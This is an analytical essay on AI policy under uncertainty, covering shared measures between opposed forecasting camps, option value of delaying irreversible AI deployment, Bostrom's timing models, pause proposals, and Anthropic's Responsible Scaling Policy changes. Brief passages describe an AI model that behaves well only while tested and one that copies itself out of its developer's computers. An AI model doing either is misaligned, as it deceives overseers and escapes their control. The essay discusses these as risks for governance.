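A good way to find robust measures is to ask people with opposed forecasts which measures they all want. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written jointly by the two camps and published in Asterisk in November 2025, does this. It grew out of a workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

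Both camps want governments to build the expertise to track and test AI. They would also require leading developers to disclose their safety measures and undergo independent audits, and would strengthen whistleblower protections. Public testing and transparency rules therefore pass this test too. The article does not mention DNA screening, and the agreed measures do not include limits on releasing model weights.

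Some of the agreement is more surprising. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the others that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. All of them would bar today's AI from autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions, and all think that improving AI rapidly in secret would be dangerous. The AI 2027 team agrees that it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy.

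The two camps agree only up to what the article calls strong AGI, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people. This is a higher bar than doing most valuable mental work as well as people do. The AI 2027 team thinks such systems will probably arrive within a decade. It also thinks alignment is essential, because every other means of control will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other controls to keep working. They doubt that a laboratory can produce strong AGI without long experience in the real world, but concede that their view will have proved wrong if it arrives and companies deploy it within ten years. The shared measures are thus meant mainly for the period before strong AGI, and the two camps disagree about how long that period will last.

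The gap widened in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published its own recommendation. In its *AI 2040*, the US and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries advance slowly and safely. This would require the central control that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose.

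A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked what harm the plan would do if progress turned out to be slow anyway. The reader guessed that its supporters would rather make an ordinary future worse than mishandle a dangerous one, and more or less agreed with them. This argument also assumes that under-preparing is worse than over-preparing, but the plan would do far more harm than a testing agency if it proved unnecessary. The argument may still be right, but the support that both camps give to testing and audits does not extend to the plan.

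The joint article is also a limited test. None of its authors shares Andreessen's view that regulation mainly slows growth, and people who do might reject even the reporting rules. The two camps can also share a mistake. They all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and AI's mathematical results in 2026 already count against that. Their agreement is good evidence that a measure does not depend on either camp's long-range forecast, but much weaker evidence that the agreed measures are enough.

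Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, look for agreement about aims instead. They argue that to gain the benefits of AI, humanity needs a way of living with it in which people keep meaningful agency, and enough stability among rival powers to build that way of living. Editors at Fudan University in Shanghai read the paper as a case for keeping humanity's options open. Many people could accept both aims and still disagree about measures. For instance, a limit on releasing model weights might make rivalry more stable, but it would take agency away from everyone outside a few companies.

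### AGI Rideout, a national-security version

Frelinger and Mueller look for a robust policy for relations between the US and China. Like Mitre, they worry that the race to AGI could itself cause a war, especially if leaders believe that the first country to reach it will dominate the others permanently.

The name of Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, AGI Rideout, comes from nuclear planning. In the 1950s people feared that a surprise attack could destroy a superpower's weapons, so leaders felt pressure to act at once in a crisis. By the late 1960s both sides had weapons that could survive a first strike, so leaders could wait. In a September podcast from RAND (2026), Frelinger says that "time is an asset" and that the system had become more forgiving of mistakes. AGI Rideout aims to give the US a similar ability to absorb a shock by making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing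 ways to counter a rival's fast-changing military uses of AI. Frelinger and Mueller compare the path to AGI to unmapped rapids, where a boat has to stay upright before its speed matters.

The strategy does well on the first two questions to ask of any proposal. It helps if China takes the lead, if the US leads and China panics, and if AGI never arrives but both governments fear it. Secure computer systems and better defences would be useful even if AI fell short of expectations. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) adds that a country's long-run gain from AI is its benefits minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. So resilience could be a competitive advantage even in peacetime.

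The strategy's hidden assumptions are more doubtful. Frelinger and Mueller expect the transition to be uneven and possibly much longer than some people imagine. Nuclear forces took years to become survivable, and if AI went from ordinary to decisive within months, nobody would have time to develop countermeasures. The strategy also deals mainly with conflict between states. Deterrence may not work on an AGI outside human control, and an AI industry built to withstand attack might be harder to shut down in an emergency.

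Frelinger and Mueller also assume that governments have only limited power to influence the technology, which makes it natural to prepare for any outcome instead of trying to slow AI down. But if the US and China could verify a limit on AI development, Rideout would leave a valuable protection unused.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* also opposes waiting, but for a different reason. It argues that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, so threatening to sabotage the project is a form of self-defence. If a rival were about to gain such power, Rideout would be a terrible policy. But unlike Rideout, the threat is suited to only one outcome. If the project would have produced only a useful, ordinary technology, carrying out the threat could start a war for nothing.

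In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and assurance alongside resilience. Mutual restraint needs China's cooperation, whereas the US could begin most of Rideout alone. The two proposals fit together fairly well, because a country takes less of a risk in agreeing to hold back if it expects to survive a rival's lead.

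## Timing decisions that cannot be reversed

A government can create a testing agency or a DNA screening rule now and reverse the decision later. But a company cannot recall model weights once it has published them, and nobody could shut down an AGI that had escaped human control. Before irreversible steps like these, a government has to decide when to act as well as whether to act.

### The value of keeping a choice open

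Economists developed the theory of irreversible decisions in the 1970s, while studying damage to nature. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed irreversible development more generally. If a step is irreversible, its results are uncertain and more information is coming, then waiting has a value that a simple expected-value calculation leaves out. This option value is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until more is known.

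Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a powerful new AI system that nobody can withdraw once it is in wide use. There is an 80% chance that the system is safe and yields 100, and a 20% chance that it is unsafe and causes a loss of 300. Deploying it now therefore has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, while a permanent ban has a value of 0. The government could also wait while researchers test the system, but it would lose 5 because any benefits would come later.

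A hasty analyst would assume that the system will still be worth 20 after the wait, subtract 5 and conclude that waiting is worse. But that assumes the government will deploy the system whatever the tests find. If it cancels deployment when a test reveals a fault, the value of waiting depends on how many unsafe systems the tests catch:

| Unsafe systems caught | Value of waiting | Compared with deploying now |
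|---|---|---|
| All | 80 − 0 − 5 = 75 | 55 better |
| Half | 80 − 30 − 5 = 45 | 25 better |
| None | 80 − 60 − 5 = 15 | 5 worse |

If the tests catch a share c of the unsafe systems, waiting is worth 15 + 60c. Waiting is better only if this value exceeds 20, which requires c to be above 1/12.

These figures assume no false alarms. If the tests catch half of the unsafe systems but also lead the government to ban a share f of the safe ones, waiting is worth 45 − 80f. Waiting is then the better choice only if f is below about 31%.

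Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Let B(1) be the later benefit of going ahead and B(0) the later benefit of holding back. Then

option value = E[max(B(0), B(1))] − max(E[B(0)], E[B(1)]),

where E means the expected value. The first term is the average result of choosing after the facts are known, and the second is the result of choosing now on the averages. With perfect tests, the example gives 80 − 20 = 60, before the cost of waiting. The difference is never negative, and it does not depend on the decision-maker disliking risk. Fisher admits that "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author" have used the averages anyway.

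Waiting has option value only if the decision-maker might learn something that would change the decision. That value also depends on where the information comes from. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann 1985) notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is reasonable for a forest, but much of the evidence about an AI system comes from building it and watching people use it, so a government that forbids both may wait a long time and learn little. The government may learn more from a small release it can still reverse than from either a ban or a full launch.

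### Delay can be irreversible too

Caution can also cause permanent losses. The OECD points out that a policy may require spending on equipment that has only one use, and nobody gets that money back if the policy proves unnecessary. For AI, the greatest permanent loss from delay could be lives.

About 170,000 people die every day (Nick Bostrom, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026). If a 90-day pause postponed effective treatments for most causes of death by 90 days, around 15 million people who might have lived would die. This figure is an upper limit that assumes a very capable AI. Most medical advances go through long trials before they reach many patients, so AI systems short of AGI would probably not reduce death rates quickly.

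A rival may also take the lead while the government waits. Suppose that in the invented example a rival might release the same system untested. The rival would collect the benefits if the system were safe, but the government would still lose 300 if it were unsafe, so the expected value of such a release to the government is −60. If the government's tests would catch half of the unsafe systems, waiting is better than deploying now only when the chance of such a release is below about 23%.

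A pause may also never end. If the same tests would catch half of the unsafe systems but the pause might become a permanent ban with a value of 0, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of permanence is below 50%. Bostrom compares repeated delay to a swimmer who means to go into cold water but keeps thinking "not today". Officials might likewise postpone each launch date, especially if they were healthy enough to wait. Competition would probably prevent this, but an international body with sole control over the date would face none.

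### Bostrom's models

Bostrom's paper is the most detailed attempt to weigh deaths during a delay against the risk of disaster. It surprised many readers because Bostrom has been a leading writer on the risk of human extinction. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. The paper treats AGI and superintelligence together and defines neither precisely.

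The paper takes a person-affecting view, which here means that it counts only the interests of people now alive. It leaves future generations for later work. On that basis, the simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

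(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97%. The limit is this high mainly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40 and the limit would be 33%.

A second model allows a delay during which safety research reduces the risk. In each year of delay about 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes, so waiting is worthwhile only while the risk falls fast enough to make up for those deaths. The best wait is

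t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the initial risk, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best wait is zero. Here are some results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% | Remaining risk in the 50% case |
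|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 50% |
| 5% | None | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3% |

The best delay is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. If the research achieves almost nothing, people die during the delay for little benefit, and if it works very quickly, a short delay is enough. Bostrom finds that a longer wait is usually better if people care less about years in the distant future, or value the first extra decades of life more than later ones. The wait should be shorter if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, or if policy gives priority to the worst off, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. In most of the cases Bostrom examines, the best delay is still no more than a few years.

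The later models are more useful to policymakers because they separate the time before AGI is possible from a pause between building it and deploying it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and get help from it. He assumes a burst of progress for weeks or months, about a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to pause for months or a few years once AGI exists, and sometimes to hurry to reach that stage.

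One version of the model includes safety tests. The decision-maker starts out not knowing whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between, and runs a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. The best policy is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working on safety if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a date in advance. This is another example of option value. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

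The advice to build the system quickly and then pause before deploying it assumes that the system is safe until it is deployed. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that a powerful enough model could copy itself out of the developer's computers before its training was complete. In that case, a pause between building and deployment would start too late. The advice also assumes that a developer is able to pause. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses part of its lead to take extra precautions, but he acknowledges that no company clearly leads at present and that any lead is a matter of months.

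Bostrom does not claim that the models support a particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that mattered more. An exemption for national security could push the work into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance suddenly when it ended.

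### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the paper he is criticizing leaves future generations out of its calculation. The paper also measures mainly the length and quality of people's lives, with little attention to their other preferences. Häggström doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. The paper doesn't discuss consent either, and he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence.

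Häggström also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to avoid criticism. Readers will remember the striking comparison with surgery, but if anyone objects to it, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies.

Readers who debated the paper with Bostrom online made similar criticisms. One pointed to a footnote that lets the probability of disaster be read as the share of humanity that dies. In the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. The reader argued that nearly everyone would find that plan horrific, and that the gamble is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because it would probably leave no one alive to have children.

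Bostrom replied that the model only identifies when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be misleading. The simple model leaves out fairness and the diminishing value of extra years, so the paper goes on to more complicated ones. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected numbers are the same.

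Other readers said that people want the world to continue and their children to have good lives. Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view is not his complete moral position, and that it helps to analyse a complicated question one part at a time. He added that concern for one's children favours a later launch than concern for one's parents does. He also thinks that governments in practice come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends.

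Some objections concern what the models leave out. The models don't include an AGI that serves a few powerful people and makes everyone else's life worse than death. This is an extreme form of an outcome that a government would probably consider. Several readers asked why better medicine without superintelligence got so little attention. Bostrom agreed that progress against ageing would justify a longer wait.

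In the basic timing model, a year of safety research lowers the risk and shortens the remaining wait by exactly one year, so a calculation that recommends waiting three years today would recommend waiting two years next year. This answers a reader's worry that the calculation would recommend three years again every year, because the people then alive would always have 40 years left.

The best length for the delay depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best for someone who gives equal weight to all possible future people, provided that the delay reduces the risk of extinction. A legislator who gives future people some weight should therefore treat the waits in the table as too short. The advice to pause late depends much less on whose interests count, since people with either view would want the delay to come when people can learn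 the most from it.

### What an open-ended treaty could teach

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration. As Bostrom describes it, the treaty would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps after a team of genetically engineered geniuses has worked out how to do it safely. During the delay, people would learn from theory and from becoming cleverer themselves, but little from new AI systems, because nobody would be allowed to build any.

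That makes sense if disaster is nearly certain. In the invented example, deployment is worth less than a permanent ban if the chance that the system is unsafe exceeds 25%, so a delay is then worthwhile even if nobody learns anything from it. But if the chance is 10%, immediate deployment is worth 60, and people would have to learn a great deal under the treaty to justify decades of waiting.

The treaty would improve on a narrow pause by also covering computing infrastructure and algorithms, which would make AI less likely to leap ahead when the ban ended. But Bostrom considers a tightly enforced global ban especially likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. A weakly enforced ban might leave AI to the least cooperative governments.

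### What a wait of two or three months could teach

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a waiting period for new models, perhaps 60 to 90 days, instead of a pause. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that safety work would be exempt and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The delay would come when a real model was available to study, which is when Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest.

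A company can make good use of a short delay. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and moved staff to security and monitoring, which helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But the count does not show how serious the issues were, and a weakness in a computer system is easier to recognise than a model that behaves well only while people are testing it.

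Amodei had earlier argued for a longer period. In September, he wrote that "an extra year or two" of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Four 90-day waits would total about a year, but they would delay progress by less because researchers could keep working with older models.

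For now, Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if people lose control of AI after six more generations, this wait would delay that loss by 84 days. By the same reasoning, the proposed legal wait would delay it by 12 to 18 months. Häggström considers both delays far too short. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a sensible driver would stop the car. He thinks Anthropic should stop even if its competitors do not.

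The case against stopping alone is that others would carry on. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds 6 to 12 months. A company that waited 90 days alone could fall behind an American competitor. A law requiring the wait would bind all the American companies, but two to four such waits could use up their lead over China unless export controls or an agreement slowed Chinese developers too.

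The United States and China do not look close to agreeing on a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei's September essay, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The two governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

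In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants Dario Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. The answer would show whether Amodei mainly fears losing the lead to China or losing the benefits of AI. A treaty that China could be trusted to keep would remove only the first of these objections to a pause.

The agency's power to extend the wait could give the plan real option value. If the wait always ended on day 90, a company could go ahead even if tests had found a serious fault, unless some other rule prevented it. But the agency could also use this power to turn a short wait into a very long one. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

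A government can also prepare to pause without pausing yet. Anthropic, which has dropped an earlier commitment to pause under certain conditions, wrote in June 2026 that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (manton, 2026) quotes this statement and remarks that a pause would suit a company whose revenue kept coming in while its competitors stood still. The suspicion is fair, but the option would be useful whoever proposed it. For a US government AGI project, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends both emergency procedures for stopping work and research on ways to verify that other countries have stopped. These preparations would probably cost far less than a pause, and without them a government that discovered a danger might be unable to act on it.

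### Agreements that must come before the winner is known

Waiting for information can also destroy a chance to cooperate. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from fire insurance, but only if they agree to it before the house burns down. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this to AGI. Countries may all prefer a promise to share the gains while they don't yet know which of them will come out ahead, but once one is sure of winning, it has little reason to sign.

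In Forethought's main example, the US and China each have 10 units of resources and an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Or they could agree in advance to take 5,000 each. Forethought assumes that each government values resources logarithmically, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth as much as a guaranteed 100 units, because √(10,000 × 1) = 100. The agreement gives each side 50 times that amount.

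As the odds become uneven, the stronger country gains less from an equal split. Once its chance of winning passes about 92%, it would rather gamble on winning than split equally. The two countries might still agree on an unequal split, but the weaker one would get less than it could have had earlier.

The result depends heavily on how governments value resources. If each valued every unit equally, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units and neither would gain from sharing. A government that wanted supremacy for its own sake would be even less interested in sharing. But many governments would probably be most afraid of ending up with almost nothing, which would give them a strong reason to sign early.

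Enforcing a deal about post-AGI outcomes is a harder problem. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful countries have often broken their promises once they could. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow at matching rates under inspection, so that neither could suddenly pull ahead, or could build AI systems that enforce the agreement even against their owners. The first method fails if a country can develop the decisive technology in secret. The second requires each government to trust AI systems that nobody has tested in that role.

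An early agreement may also be unwise, because people would make lasting commitments before understanding what they were giving up. Forethought recalls that in the 1990s the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. To prevent something similar with wealth from AI, Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can sign away, perhaps to 10% of their eventual claim, and allowing an arbiter to cancel agreements that were clearly mistaken when people made them.

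Countries could instead sign an agreement for a limited period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be, and this made it easier to sign. But if one country were far ahead in AI when an AI agreement came up for review, it could demand better terms, and each country would have a reason to race for a stronger position before the agreement expired.

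## Deciding in advance what will change the policy

A government can adopt what planners call an adaptive policy, which names in advance the events that would make the government change course. A fixed review date, like the one in the Antarctic Treaty, suits AI poorly because the date may come too late if AI develops quickly, or before anyone has learned much if AI develops slowly.

### How an adaptive policy works

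Much of the method comes from RAND. In the early 1990s James Dewar and colleagues there described assumption-based planning, developed for the US Army. Planners using it look for assumptions that a plan depends on and that events could plausibly overturn. In 2001 Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave applied similar ideas to public policy. In an adaptive policy, the government takes a first step that it can defend on present knowledge, writes down what has to stay true for that step to work, and picks indicators that would show if this were changing. A trigger is an observable condition, named in advance, that calls for a review or a set response. The policy also has to state the response and who must carry it out.

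Finding the assumptions is often the hardest part. It can help to imagine that the policy has failed badly and ask why. A policy of testing AI models before release might have failed because a company used a dangerous model internally for months, or because the model detected the tests and behaved well during them. Each explanation suggests something to watch, such as how widely companies use unreleased models or how often model outputs refer to being tested.

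A trigger also has to leave enough time to respond. Suppose a government needs new security rules in force before AI can complete tasks that take a person 100 hours, and that noticing the change and passing the rules would take nine months. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(9/7), or about 2.4, in that time. The trigger should therefore be set at tasks that take a person about 41 hours.

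### A trigger for job losses

Help for workers is a good place to try this, because governments already measure unemployment every month. Shenk, Girven and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, report on a series of RAND games about economic crises caused by AI. They recommend emergency fiscal tools that legislators authorise beforehand and that start when job losses cross a threshold. Here is what such a policy might look like in the United States, with invented numbers:

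| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| First step | Congress funds ordinary retraining and passes a standby law on unemployment benefits |
| Assumption | AI will displace workers slowly enough for existing programmes to cope |
| Indicator | The unemployment rate in the occupations most exposed to AI, on a list that a panel of economists updates yearly |
| Trigger | The three-month average of this rate rises 1.5 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous 12 months, while the same measure for other occupations rises by less than 0.5 points |
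| Response | Benefits for people from the exposed occupations last 26 weeks longer, and Congress reviews the whole policy within 60 days |
| Who acts | The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the figures, and the labor secretary must start payments within 30 days |
| End | Payments stop after 18 months unless Congress renews them |

The trigger is modelled on one the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 for sending people money automatically at the start of a recession. Her condition was a rise of half a percentage point in the national unemployment rate, measured in the same way. The US met that condition in the summer of 2024 and no recession followed, so even a rule with an excellent record can give a false alarm.

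Suppose the exposed occupations have 20 million workers and their unemployment rate rises from 3% to 4.5%, so that 900,000 of them are unemployed. If all of them drew an extra $400 a week for the full 26 weeks, the government would pay about $9.4 billion. A false alarm would therefore be expensive, but the money would go to unemployed people who could use it whether or not AI had caused their job losses. A special tax on AI companies would need much better evidence that AI was the cause.

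The draft also has a serious gap, because its trigger can miss a slow rise. If the rate climbed by a quarter of a point a month, the trigger would go off in the seventh month. At a tenth of a point a month, it would never go off, even though the rate would rise by six points in five years, because the average would never be more than 1.2 points above its 12-month low. The law needs a second trigger for slow change, such as a rise of three points above the 2025 level. It also needs a measure of hiring, because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job and so leave out graduates who have never had a job.

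### Early action on thin evidence or late action on strong evidence

The unemployment trigger takes effect only after people have lost their jobs, but that delay is tolerable because late benefits still help. A government that waited to observe the harm from an AI-assisted pandemic would act too late.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 countries and international organisations, calls this problem the evidence dilemma. According to its second edition, published in February 2026, AI's abilities change quickly, but evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

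The risk of biological weapons shows how hard it can be to get the evidence in time. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high, since an attacker needs more than knowledge. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

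An if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated step if a stated trigger is met, eases the dilemma. People can argue about the response beforehand, so that once the evidence arrives they only have to decide whether it meets the condition. They still have to choose how much evidence to require, and that should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. One worrying test result could justify a review or extra monitoring. An order to stop selling a widely used model should require more evidence, perhaps the same result from two independent teams.

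### RAND's triggers and the evidence of late 2026

Sarma and colleagues propose tying security measures to demonstrated capabilities and help for workers to observed economic effects, while supporting research without waiting for a trigger. They note that this scheme could fail because waiting to observe job losses assumes that disruption takes years. If AI quickly automated a wide range of mental work, retraining might not help, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time. They also note that the categories overlap, since a single demonstration can be both a security problem and a reason to invest.

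Two conditions have been suggested that should make planners revise any policy that assumes AGI is a long way off. One is that AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own. The other is that AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research.

On the available measurements, AI has not clearly met the first condition. Todd expected AI to manage six-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Two working weeks are about 80 hours, which is a little under four doublings from six hours. AI would reach that length in early 2029 if task length doubled every seven months, or in spring 2028 if it doubled every four. But the condition doesn't specify a success rate, and AI could meet it years earlier if a single finished project counts than if four in five attempts have to succeed.

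AI seems to be about halfway to the second condition, at least at one company. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Zvi Mowshowitz lists the figure in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* among the facts critics hold against the company. Claude worked under human supervision, the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it's unclear whether "led" means the same as "substantially automated".

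Yet AI research was already speeding up before AI did half of it. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but the trial with experienced programmers showed that such impressions are unreliable. A planner who tracked only the share of research that was automated would have missed the acceleration that the trigger was meant to detect.

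Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when they are reached, and the right response depends on circumstances. AI has passed professional exams and beaten tests designed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. When they wrote, the best models scored well below experts on FrontierMath, which AI has since nearly solved.

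That history can also support the opposite conclusion. Nobody had promised to act when AI passed those milestones, so the lack of action isn't surprising. A trigger that requires only reassessment is easy to satisfy by holding a meeting. The best evidence on whether firmer promises work comes from Anthropic, which made some in 2023 and rewrote them in 2026.

### Anthropic's promises of 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when its models could do little more than chat. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know which safeguards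 such models would need.

The original text of Anthropic's policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic hoped the policy would press its own staff to finish safeguards and encourage other companies to adopt similar rules. It also hoped that if a model crossed a threshold, this would persuade governments and competitors that the danger was real. No company could probably implement the most demanding safeguards alone, but governments might be willing to help by the time those safeguards were needed.

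The first two hopes largely came true. Anthropic built filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it put ASL-3 safeguards into effect as a precaution, without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the British institute GovAI, that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

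The policy also had an escape clause. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. The second version, from October 2024, broadened the clause so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards and urge the US government to regulate if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Mengesha points out that this clause relaxes a promise but does not improve the response to a crisis.

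Anthropic also made smaller changes. A review in 2024 found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and the company extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. According to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy, version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. That version took effect on May 14, 2025, the same month as the ASL-3 safeguards. Both changes may have been sensible, but they show how easily a company can amend a commitment when the time comes to meet it.

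### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had and changed what it promised for the future:

| Subject | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks above an acceptable level | Implied that Anthropic would pause | Does not mention a pause |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Set for two levels ahead | Set for the next level only |
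| Security against theft by states | A commitment by Anthropic | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must show how it has reduced the risks | No separate threshold |
| Public reporting | Mostly about individual models | Adds regular reports on overall risk and a list of safety goals |

The new Risk Reports come out every three to six months. They cover public models and some internal ones, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. The Frontier Safety Roadmap, the list of goals, is not binding, but Anthropic publicly grades its own progress. For example, one goal was to build a system that could find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal, by its own assessment,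 in October 2026, almost three months early.

Competition was the company's main reason for the rewrite. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is a serious argument, but the escape clause already allowed for careless competitors. Version 3.0 replaced a promise of strong safeguards, which Anthropic could weaken if others didn't match them, with a promise of weaker ones, which it will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

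Anthropic also found its thresholds far more ambiguous than expected. Two weeks before the rewrite, it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not do an entry-level researcher's job, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Uncertainty about its own models also made it harder to persuade others to act. Ambiguity is a good reason to redefine a threshold or to have outsiders judge whether it has been crossed, but a weaker reason to drop the response.

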